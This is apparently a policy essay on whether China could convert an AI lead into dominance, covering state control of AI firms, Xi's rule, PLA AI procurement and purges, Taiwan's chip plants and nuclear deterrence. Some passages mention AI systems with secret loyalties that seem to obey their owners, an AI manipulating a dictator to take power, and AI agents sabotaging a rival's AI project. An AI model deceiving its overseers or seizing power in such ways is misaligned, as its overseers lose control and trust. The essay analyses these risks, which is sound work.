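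The National Intelligence Law of 2017, still in force, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. American officials often cite it as proof that any Chinese company will spy on request. Other articles require agencies to respect people's lawful rights, and lawyers disagree about how much the duty to cooperate covers. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, argued during the dispute over Huawei that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse. A company probably couldn't refuse if it had no independent court to appeal to.

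The rules on software flaws are more specific. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used around the world, and told the foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. A Chinese company with a model as good as Mythos could discover thousands of flaws, and Chen Yixin's ministry already takes part in testing for them.

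Beijing also exerts control over individuals. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, and according to other reports, some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. The government has not published a general ban, so outsiders don't know how many people these limits cover.

The Manus case shows how far Beijing will go to control AI companies. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that several Chinese regulators opened reviews in January and that the authorities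 stopped two of the co-founders from leaving the country in March. In April, the NDRC ordered the parties to cancel the sale, which they had already completed.

An agency in Beijing undid an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, although a person briefed on the order had told the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning, because a finished deal is hard to undo. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus told users it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. The agency could undo the deal partly because two founders were within its reach, and probably because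 Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. It is unclear whether the two founders can travel again.

All these powers are better suited to stopping things than to creating them. Officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, but the attempt failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's. In an emergency the state could do much more, because a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets it requisition civilian property. It could occupy a laboratory in an afternoon, but it would then depend on the engineers to keep improving the models, and on someone in government who understood the work well enough to notice if the engineers didn't.

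### Does Xi rule alone?

China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. Four years later Xi began a third term as the Party's leader, with a Standing Committee of allies. Party inspectors opened more than 4.6 million disciplinary cases in his first ten years, and purges have since reached the top of the army.

Susan Shirk, a political scientist who handled China policy in the Clinton administration, calls this a return to personalist rule. In *Overreach* (2022) she describes officials who compete to prove their loyalty by taking Xi's wishes too far and are afraid to tell him when a policy is going wrong. Her examples include the rigid Covid controls and the crackdown on technology companies. By her account, Xi could easily launch a national drive for superintelligence, but officials might take it further than he intended, and he would learn of problems late.

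Victor Shih, her colleague at the University of California, San Diego, explains why a ruler would want such deputies. In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), he shows that Mao, late in life, promoted people with tainted pasts or no following because they could not threaten him. Ding Xuexiang fits part of this description. He rose as Xi's aide and never ran a province, so he has little power base apart from Xi. That makes him safe for Xi to put in charge of science and technology, and unlikely to resist an unwise order.

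Joseph Torigian, a historian at American University, doubts that China ever had strong institutions for Xi to destroy. His *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) argues that contenders won the power struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao through personal prestige, damaging secrets and control of the security forces, rather than through votes or policy debates. If he is right, the Party gave its leader enormous power long before Xi. But Torigian's 2025 biography of Xi's father also shows how poorly orders can be communicated in such a system, with deputies guessing what the leader wants and suffering when they guess wrong.

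The argument that Xi works through institutions rests on how he governs from day to day. He has issued many new Party regulations, and he relies on commissions that prepare decisions and follow up on them. In June 2025 the Politburo discussed rules requiring these commissions to coordinate other bodies without taking over their work. Delegation explains these rules more simply than the view of some foreign commentators that Xi was losing power, since no one can personally supervise 1.4 billion people. He has certainly delegated in AI, where Ding and Cai chair the two most relevant commissions.

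These scholars disagree more about China's past than about what Xi can do now. Hardly anyone thinks that Ding, Cai or the Standing Committee could stop Xi from doing something he was set on, or that he has a reliable view of what happens several levels below him. In the chip industry, for example, a Wuhan factory project with planned investment of 128 billion yuan collapsed in 2020 before it had produced chips for sale. Two years later, investigators detained the head of the national fund that pays for much of the industry. Somebody in Beijing can therefore give the orders that the fourth premise requires, but may have trouble finding out whether subordinates have carried them out.

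### Personalist rulers and war

Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, has the best evidence on whether the type of autocracy affects foreign policy. She sorted dictatorships by whether other members of the elite could punish the leader, and by whether civilians or soldiers dominated the government. She compared how often each type started militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full war. Civilian dictatorships whose elites could punish the leader started disputes no more often than democracies did, while military juntas and personalist rulers started more. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) she also found that personalist rulers did worse in the wars they started and were less likely to lose office after a defeat.

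Her reasons are that nobody can remove a personalist ruler for a reckless war, that his advisers tell him what he wants to hear, and that people who win that much power are often unusually ambitious and willing to use force. China after Mao looked like the peaceful kind of dictatorship, led by a group of civilians who could restrain each other. If Xi has turned it into a personalist dictatorship, her results suggest a greater risk of war over Taiwan.

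But China doesn't fit her scheme neatly. Its last big war was the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, which Deng Xiaoping pressed for while he was supposedly building a more collective leadership. By late 2026, Xi had been in power for fourteen years without starting a war, though Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in 2020. Most of the personalist rulers in her data also led weaker countries without nuclear weapons. Her findings are therefore some evidence about how willing Xi might be to fight for regional dominance, but very little about whether he wants global dominance.

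The next Party Congress, due in autumn 2027, could change who runs AI. Xi will be 74 and has no obvious successor. By an old convention, leaders who have reached 68 retire at a congress. Xi ignored it for himself, but if he applied it to others, Cai Qi and He Lifeng would both leave, while Ding, at 65, could stay. Not naming an heir makes a later succession struggle more likely, but an heir would become a rival to Xi. If Torigian's account of earlier struggles still applies, whoever controlled the systems that monitor other officials would start with a large advantage.

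### Officials, software and trust

Xi needs officials to carry out his orders and to tell him what is going on. AI might reduce both needs. Software that automates enforcement takes over some of the work of carrying out orders. A model could also compare millions of official reports with satellite images, bank payments and electricity use, and pick out the officials who were lying. With such a system, Xi would no longer have to trust Ding's summary of the chip industry or Cai's of public opinion. He would have less reason to listen to colleagues who disagreed with him, and in Weeks's account, colleagues keep other dictators out of wars.

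China has tried using AI to monitor its own officials. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that a system called Zero Trust, developed with the Party's discipline inspectors, had compared government databases in 30 counties and cities and caught 8,721 officials in misconduct. Several local governments then switched it off. It could flag a suspicious official but could not explain its conclusions well, and the officials it monitored had reason to dislike it. Xi could order local governments to switch it back on, but he would still need people to run it, feed it data and act on its findings, and some of them would have something to hide.

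Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in "Spirals of Delusion" (Foreign Affairs, 2022) that AI could make a dictator's information worse. People in a repressive country hide their opinions, and officials falsify figures, so a model trained on this data learns the lies. The ruler may trust the model more than he trusted his officials, because it seems to have no interests of its own. Satellite images and electricity meters are harder to falsify than opinions, so the problem is probably smaller when a model estimates factory output than when it assesses a general's loyalty.

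A ruler might also fear the system itself. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari points out that to take power in a democracy, an AI would have to get around a president, a legislature and courts, whereas in a dictatorship it might only have to manipulate one suspicious man. The danger could equally come from a person. Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups describes systems with secret loyalties, which appear to obey their owner but serve whoever trained them. Xi could not tell whom a model served by reading its weights, so he would have to rely on engineers and trust them more than he now trusts any one minister.

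His insistence that AI stay under human control may partly reflect this fear, although foreign leaders who face elections say much the same. The fear would make him cautious about handing the police or the army over to AI, but he might do it anyway if he thought Washington was about to do so first. To protect himself, he could keep several rival AI systems and enough independent officials to check each one, but he would then be relying on officials again.

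## The People's Liberation Army and AI

Xi's difficulty in trusting his subordinates matters most in the army, which has the weapons to remove him. Much of the fifth premise also depends on the PLA, because a Chinese lead in AI would give Beijing little military power unless its forces could use the technology.

PLA writers call the effort to use AI intelligentization (智能化) and treat it as the last of three stages in modernising an army. Mechanization brought in engines and armour, and informatization linked forces through sensors and networks. In an intelligentized army, AI interprets the data from those networks, recommends actions and steers some of the machines. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) finds that the PLA is still building its networks while it adds AI to them. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's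 Military*, the Pentagon thinks Beijing expects intelligentization to bring the next revolution in warfare.

The PLA hopes to beat a strong enemy by breaking the links between the enemy's forces instead of destroying those forces one by one. It would strike the radars, satellites, command posts and data links that let American ships and aircraft work together. AI would help find the weak points and speed up the attack.

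Fast targeting matters because targets move. Half an hour after a sighting, a ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. If software cuts the delay between sighting and firing to three minutes, the area shrinks to about 7 square nautical miles, not counting the missile's flight time.

### What the army asks companies to build

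The Department of Defense released its latest assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, in December 2025. It covers Chinese investment in AI for drones, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and propaganda, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025).

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected over 9,000 public requests for AI-related work that PLA bodies issued in 2023 and 2024. They examined those concerning command, sensing, communications and cyber operations.

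Many of the requests are for decision aids. One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others would predict political events abroad from news and social media. The cyber requests include one for a defensive platform that lures intruders with decoys and traces them, and another for software to test encryption methods, apparently including one the Japanese government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want to read old messages it has intercepted.

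The PLA also wants tools for deception. One request is for a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages, and another is for portable deepfake equipment for Tibet, which suggests that the PLA expects to help with control at home. But a large share of the requests are for ways to counter American strengths, especially submarines, surface ships and satellites, as one would expect of an army preparing for a war over Taiwan.

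An earlier CSET study of 2020 contracts also found a focus on undersea vehicles and on jamming American sensors. Software for command and automated targeting was then among the PLA's rarest AI purchases, but by 2023 the PLA was requesting both for every kind of warfare. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them can't show how fast demand grew.

Evidence about drones and vehicles comes mostly from exhibitions and exercises. According to a summary of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) by SANA, the Syrian state news agency, China showed a drone swarm called Atlas in 2026, along with underwater vehicles that steer themselves and Jiutian, a large drone that releases and coordinates smaller ones. PLA exercises that year combined crewed and uncrewed systems and used AI to recognise targets and divide them among weapons.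 A swarm that works in an exercise could still fail against an enemy who jams its radio links.

### Who wins the contracts

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners, of which 338 had won at least two contracts. The table covers those 338.

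| Supplier | Total value | Average contract | Top winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 | CETC, 90 contracts |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts |

The 243 companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. Some of them may have hidden ties to the state. Companies with experience in domestic surveillance also supply the army. A subsidiary of CETC, a military contractor, supplied the Xinjiang surveillance platform. iFlytek Digital, which sells speech and decision software, has close links to iFlytek, which worked on surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

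Most of the contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is roughly the price of one server with eight Nvidia H100s. The total is about 0.1 per cent of China's announced defence budget for 2023 and 2024. These figures exclude classified contracts, so the PLA certainly spends more. The number of notices from May to December rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024 (McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent).

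### DeepSeek in tenders and patents

DeepSeek's models are the best-known example of civilian AI in the PLA. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. That October, Reuters described a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek models even in their data for 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of 2024, so most of those requests must concern earlier and weaker models.

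Reuters also described systems that Chinese developers say they have made. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, presented a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University, which has close ties to the PLA, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours.

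That last claim implies that each scenario took less than five milliseconds. A language model could not reason through a battle in that time unless it ran on many chips at once. Ordinary simulation software probably did most of the computing, while DeepSeek set up the scenarios or summarised the results.

A tender is evidence that some PLA office wants a product and has money for it. A company must then win the contract, build a prototype and pass the PLA's tests. After that, the PLA has to order the system in quantity, connect it to its networks and train troops to use it. A patent is even weaker evidence, because an inventor can describe a method without building anything.

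CSET's two collections cover the same two years and contain more than 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards, or about one award for every three requests. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many requests lead to awards, because CSET did not match individual requests to awards. The true rate could be higher, since the PLA doesn't publish every award. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether any of the proposals led to a working system that the PLA adopted.

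The PLA's best-documented uses of AI are modest. In early 2025 Chinese military hospitals announced that they were using DeepSeek to suggest treatments to doctors. The PLA may also have combat uses for AI, but it keeps any such uses secret.

Military use of a model is also weak evidence about its developer. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA can run its models without asking. The American official said that DeepSeek had willingly helped the military, but gave no public proof. PLA researchers had earlier built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, without Meta's permission. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reports that Chinese researchers have distilled models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train systems for defence work.

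### How much military-civil fusion delivers

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve the armed forces. Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007 and Xi made the policy a priority. Officials now use the term less in public. Cheung describes a broader successor, "national strategic integration", which joins the most important parts of the economy, the research system and the military.

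Many American officials believe the policy gives the PLA quick access to civilian AI. The Pentagon's report, as quoted by DefenseScoop, more cautiously calls it an "opportunity" to use private breakthroughs. Jeffrey Ding finds that China trails the United States on this measure.

The public record mostly supports Ding. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. That ceiling is twice what all 243 private Chinese companies in the CSET table won in two years. That December the Pentagon opened a platform intended to give millions of its staff Google's Gemini, and announced that xAI's Grok would follow. Nobody has documented anything comparable in the PLA, although its internal networks are closed to outsiders.

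The comparison is slightly unfair to China, because the American figures are upper limits and the Chinese figures exclude secret work. Chinese procurement has become more open. In the CSET data, private bidders won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they were listed, and state-owned companies won 63 per cent. But the notices list only the three best bids, so they omit many losing bidders. Many PLA requests exclude companies less than three years old, which rules out the newest AI firms.

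Beijing's advantage lies more in its power to compel companies than in speed. Anthropic could set limits on military use of its models and defend them in public, though it suffered consequences for doing so. A Chinese company would find that very hard. If Beijing thought it was about to fight a war, it could order the best laboratories to work for the PLA, regardless of how procurement had worked before.

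The PLA will still need chips. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in 2025 that the PLA would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. Running existing models takes few enough chips that smugglers can supply them, so export controls hinder the PLA much less than they hinder a laboratory that wants to train the world's best model.

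### What PLA writers worry about

Chinese military authors often doubt that AI will work as promised. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their journal articles for CSET in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The articles' writers complained of poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and feared that AI systems would fail unpredictably or that an enemy could deceive them. Authors who want larger research budgets have a reason to stress such problems, but American military researchers have similar worries.

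Getting training data is particularly difficult for the PLA, which last fought a major war in 1979. It can film its own exercises, but an image recogniser trained on that footage may fail when the enemy uses smoke, decoys and unfamiliar equipment. According to SANA, the American commission's 2026 report cites Chinese researchers who see a lack of varied, real-world data as an obstacle for uncrewed systems. Records of how Russian drones performed in Ukraine could help fill the gap.

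PLA writers disagree less about who should be in command. *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, has argued that people should plan and machines should carry out the plan. PLA units have a political commissar as well as a commander, and a Party committee makes the important decisions. The Party therefore has its own reason to insist that people stay in command, since the committee would have no say over targets if software chose them in seconds.

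Yet the leadership also doubts its officers. For about a decade the PLA has criticised commanders under the slogan of the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the PLA wants decision aids so much. But an officer who can't judge a battle will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong. The same researchers warn that relying too heavily on such systems could cause miscalculation and escalate a crisis.

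### Two men left on the commission

The regional commands, the services and the separate forces for cyber and space operations all report to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission had seven members after the 2022 Party congress, but only two remained by early November 2026. Most of the dates below come from The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), a secondary account that draws on Chinese and foreign press reports.

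| Member in 2022 | Main role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation January 2026, expelled from the Party September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Last seen August 2023, expelled June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation January 2026, expelled September 2026 |
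| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Expelled October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025, the only one left since August 2026 |

China's legislature removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state version of the commission in late August (The News International, *China removes top generals from Military Commission*, 2026). On 21 September, the authorities announced the two generals' expulsion from the Party, alleging disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*, 2026). A meeting of the Central Committee from 26 to 29 October confirmed 33 expulsions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had already counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026.

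Some observers think the purge has strengthened Xi. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, reports the American commission's conclusion that no Chinese leader since Mao has held so much military authority. The commission also found that the PLA was still progressing steadily towards readiness to invade Taiwan in 2027. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, describes disruption and progress at the same time. He and the Pentagon wrote before Zhang Youxia fell, but the commission reached a similar judgement ten months afterwards.

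The other reading is that Xi does not trust his generals and has lost some of the best. Zhang Youxia was one of his closest military allies. Mint's *China expels 2 top generals ‘disloyal’ to CCP* points out that Zhang and Liu were the only members of the commission who had fought in a war. Chinese officers use the phrase "peace disease" for the habits of an army that has gone too long without fighting. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle and devotes a chapter to exploiting its weaknesses.

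The empty seats support this second reading. If Xi had removed opponents to make room for loyal replacements, he could have appointed them at the Central Committee's meetings in October 2025 or October 2026, but five seats are still vacant. He may want to keep the commission small, but it is hard to run a modern army through one deputy known for investigating other officers.

Both readings can be true, because Xi can dismiss any general and still not know whether the army can fight. Outsiders can use satellites and budgets to count ships and missiles, which have kept increasing. It is much harder for them to tell whether a frightened officer would report that a new weapon did not work.

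Corruption makes this worse for AI. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that, according to American intelligence assessments, some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel. An inspector can find the water by opening the missile, but it is harder to expose a targeting program that performs well only on the supplier's own test images. Li Shangfu ran the PLA's equipment department for five years before he became defense minister.

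### Instrument, brake or contender

There is strong evidence that the Party intends to use the PLA to dominate the region. The Department of Defense reports that the PLA's goals for 2027 include "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan and the ability to deter other countries in the region. The requests for submarine detection and satellite tracking fit those goals.

The evidence that the PLA is an instrument of global dominance is much weaker. Pentagon officials say the army is part of an ambition to make China the world's most powerful nation, but that it currently focuses on the island chain from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. They say only that it is "logical" for a richer China to build forces with worldwide reach, which is a forecast based on wealth. China's only acknowledged overseas military base is in Djibouti, though it also has access to a naval base in Cambodia.

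Soldiers can also restrain a government by refusing its orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the army group nearest Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Party replaced him, sent the troops anyway and later imprisoned him. His refusal did not stop the massacre, but a wider refusal might have. Armed drones would remove the possibility of such a refusal, as Amodei fears.

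It is much less clear whether generals restrain Xi abroad. Some foreign commentators have suggested that Zhang Youxia thought the 2027 timetable unrealistic. No public document confirms this, and the official charges concern loyalty and money. If he told Xi so, his fall will discourage others from doing the same. The army's weaknesses might still hold Xi back, but only if he finds out about them before a war starts.

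The possibility that the PLA would use AI to take power for itself has the least support. State media accused Zhang and Liu of forming "cliques and factions", but the Party often makes that charge against fallen officials, and it has published no evidence of a plot. The army has taken part in power struggles before. In 1976 Marshal Ye Jianying helped to arrest Mao's widow and her allies, but he did so on behalf of another Party leader, not to set up military rule.

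The PLA also lacks the best models. It has engineers and some computing power of its own, since one of its universities built the Tianhe supercomputers. But nobody has found evidence that it has trained a frontier model, and its public contracts are far too small to pay for one. A general who wanted a frontier model would have to seize a civilian laboratory and win over its staff.

A coup might not need a frontier model, however. An officer who plans one today has to persuade other commanders, any of whom could inform on him. If a few people could direct thousands of armed drones, he would need fewer accomplices. The Party now guards against coups by splitting authority among commanders, commissars and separate security forces. It could divide control of the drones in the same way, but that would slow their use, and Xi would still have to find several people he trusted to share control.

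## From a Chinese lead to regional or global dominance

Suppose that Xi can trust his army after all, and that in 2028 a Chinese laboratory builds AI that no American laboratory will match for a year. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) starts from a similar assumption and concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". Beijing would have to find tasks that add to its power and get the AI to do them more cheaply than other means could. CNAS thinks this could sometimes be unworkable.

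The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In those four years the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want another war. A Chinese leader with powerful AI might have more ways to use a lead, including force, faster growth, other countries' dependence on Chinese technology, and influence over their politics.

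### Force and distance

Fully autonomous weapons come first on Amodei's list of tools for seizing power. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all coordinated by a more powerful AI. To seize power with them, China would have to design the drones, build them, train units to use them, get them to the enemy, win, and then hold the territory. Building them would be the easiest step for China because it has more factories than any other country.

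AI helps least with getting drones to their targets. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, well within range of larger drones launched from the mainland. California is about 10,000 kilometres away, so a swarm would have to cross the Pacific on ships or aircraft that the Americans could attack. China could also smuggle drones in beforehand. In June 2025 Ukraine struck several Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that it had hidden in lorries and driven deep into the country. That raid destroyed aircraft, but conquering a country takes a force that can stay and be resupplied.

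Cyberattacks avoid the problem of distance. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American AI agents disrupt China's main AI project and slow its progress by 40 per cent. If Chinese agents did the same to American laboratories, a 12-month lead would grow to almost 17 months within a year. But defenders can use AI too. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security flaws in one month than they had in all of 2025. Amodei argues that defence fails against an attacker with much better AI. Even then, a country whose power stations stopped working might give in to a limited demand, or it might fire missiles.

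Beijing could therefore plausibly take control of the waters and islands near its coast by force. Going further would mean moving an army across an ocean to fight states with nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan and its chip plants

In 2023 CSIS published a war game that simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won when Taiwan fought alone. An advantage in AI would not have to be enormous to change such results, especially if it helped the PLA find the American submarines that sink the invasion fleet. Submarines are easier to find in the strait than in the open Pacific because the strait is shallow and close to Chinese bases.

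Taiwan also matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors there. The estimates given earlier were about 16 million H100-equivalents for American compute and about 2 million for Chinese-owned compute. In 2026 Nvidia should make about 23 million more and Huawei about 0.9 million. The table uses these figures to illustrate the effect of losing TSMC's Taiwanese plants for one year. The assumptions are that all of Nvidia's output goes to American owners, that factories elsewhere could replace a tenth of that output, and that China imports nothing.

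| After one year | American compute (millions) | Chinese compute (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 39 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| Plants destroyed | 18.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Plants destroyed and sanctions halve Huawei's output | 18.3 | 2.4 | 7.5 |

Destroying the plants would leave the United States with at least six times as much compute as China, but it would stop the gap from widening. China would gain the most from this if it had few chips and led because of a secret method, since it would fear the Americans learning the method and running it on far more hardware. But China would lose access to the chips it rents abroad. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost China almost 17 per cent of its output in the first year, and the United States almost 7 per cent.

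Capturing the plants in working order would be far more valuable. If China could run them, it would control most of those 23 million H100-equivalents a year, and a regional victory could give Beijing the compute for a global lead. But the plants need spare parts and engineers from ASML, chemicals from Japan and memory from South Korea. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. In 2021, two American strategists, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded. Better AI might help Chinese engineers learn to run and repair the machines on their own, but probably not within a year.

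Being behind could also push Beijing towards war. In AI 2027, China considers attacking when the American project has five times as much compute and refuses to slow down. In that scenario, China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway.

### Submarines and nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to global dominance by force, because a state that can still destroy Beijing does not have to obey it. Amodei is not confident that they will remain an obstacle, because he thinks powerful AI might find and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear forces, or attack the satellites that detect launches.

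Published research gives his worry some support. In *International Security* in 2017, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged in 2020 that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, making submarines detectable. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in a 2018 RAND study that AI could cause a nuclear war even without locating any submarines, if a state feared losing its weapons and used them first. But Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that physical limits and countermeasures would probably preserve deterrence even against very capable AI.

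AI can pick a faint sound out of noise, but a sensor has to be near enough to record it. If an underwater drone could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres. Watching 20 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 64,000 drones. China could probably build that many, but it would also have to power them for months, stop the US Navy from removing them, and get their reports through seawater, which blocks most radio signals.

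The United States usually has about eight missile submarines at sea, each with around 90 warheads. If China had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each one, and the chances were independent, it would have a 43 per cent chance of sinking all eight. At 99 per cent each, the figure rises to 92 per cent. The chances are unlikely to be independent, however, because a method that finds one submarine would probably find the others too. A breakthrough in detection could therefore make the whole fleet vulnerable at once. But Beijing could not be sure of that until it attacked, and one surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

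Attacking the warning satellites would achieve less. Early warning lets the United States fire its land-based missiles before they are hit, but submarines can retaliate without it. Cutting off the submarines' orders would be more dangerous, because American crews need a coded message before they can fire. Britain has prepared for this by having each of its missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government no longer exists.

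China would also have to disarm or intimidate the seven other nuclear-armed states, including Russia, whose arsenal is about as large as the American one. Amodei does not claim that any of this is likely to succeed, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence and wants nuclear-armed democracies to protect their forces better. That is good advice, but it does not show that China would probably succeed. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that faster AGI development could strengthen strategic stability.

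He also suggests that an attacker might avoid provoking a nuclear response. A drone swarm might seem too mild to justify one, or the attacker might use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that there was never an obvious moment to respond. The point about drones is strongest for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and no treaty that obliges Washington to defend it. An American president might well refuse to risk a nuclear strike on Los Angeles to defend Taipei, so Beijing could gain regional dominance without having to find any missile submarines.

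### Outgrowing everyone else

Faster growth might let China dominate without a war. *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI could raise growth to tens of per cent a year, and that the leaders' economies would far outgrow the rest within a decade. If China grew by 30 per cent a year and everyone else by 3 per cent, China's economy would become about ten times larger relative to theirs over ten years. It could then outspend every rival on weapons, research and aid.

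Whether such a gap would last depends on how quickly others catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies and the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation narrows the gaps. In a much simpler version of the model, the gap changes at a yearly rate of (*a* − *b*) times its size, where *a* is the strength of the feedback and *b* is the rate at which followers catch up. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.4, the gap doubles in about three and a half years. If the two values are swapped, it halves in the same time.

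In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, Sytsma found that the gap between leader and followers sometimes became permanent and sometimes didn't. Experience and reinvestment can be enough to make it permanent, even without AI that improves itself. That would suit China, which could use AI in more factories than anyone else, though its shortage of hardware would limit how widely. Sytsma also found that followers gain far more by acting early, while the gap is still small. The model assumes that AI can do any human job and that nobody loses control of it.

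Countries that were behind might restrict trade, share technology or threaten force before the gap became permanent. Forethought's account of how one country might outgrow the others deliberately leaves out military intervention. A large economy also doesn't guarantee that other countries will obey. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid in 2020, China, its largest customer, restricted imports of Australian coal, barley, wine and other goods. Australia found other buyers for much of what it could no longer sell to China, and joined a submarine pact with the United States and Britain. China later lifted most of the restrictions.

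Economic pressure works better on small neighbours. In 2012 Southeast Asian foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia, the chair, would not accept language about disputes in the South China Sea. Cambodia depended heavily on Chinese aid and investment. A much richer China could probably obtain many more such favours in Asia, but to command Europe or the United States, it would need to control something their economies could not do without.

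### Chinese data centres abroad

AI might become that essential input. Alibaba already runs data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Europe, and Huawei has begun to offer Ascend systems for export. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries depended on Chinese models running on Chinese chips, Beijing could threaten to raise prices, withhold updates, copy data or switch the service off.

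In Anthropic's adverse scenario for 2028, there are many Chinese data centres abroad, running on older chips. China can spare those chips only because its own companies use American ones that they have bought, smuggled or rented.

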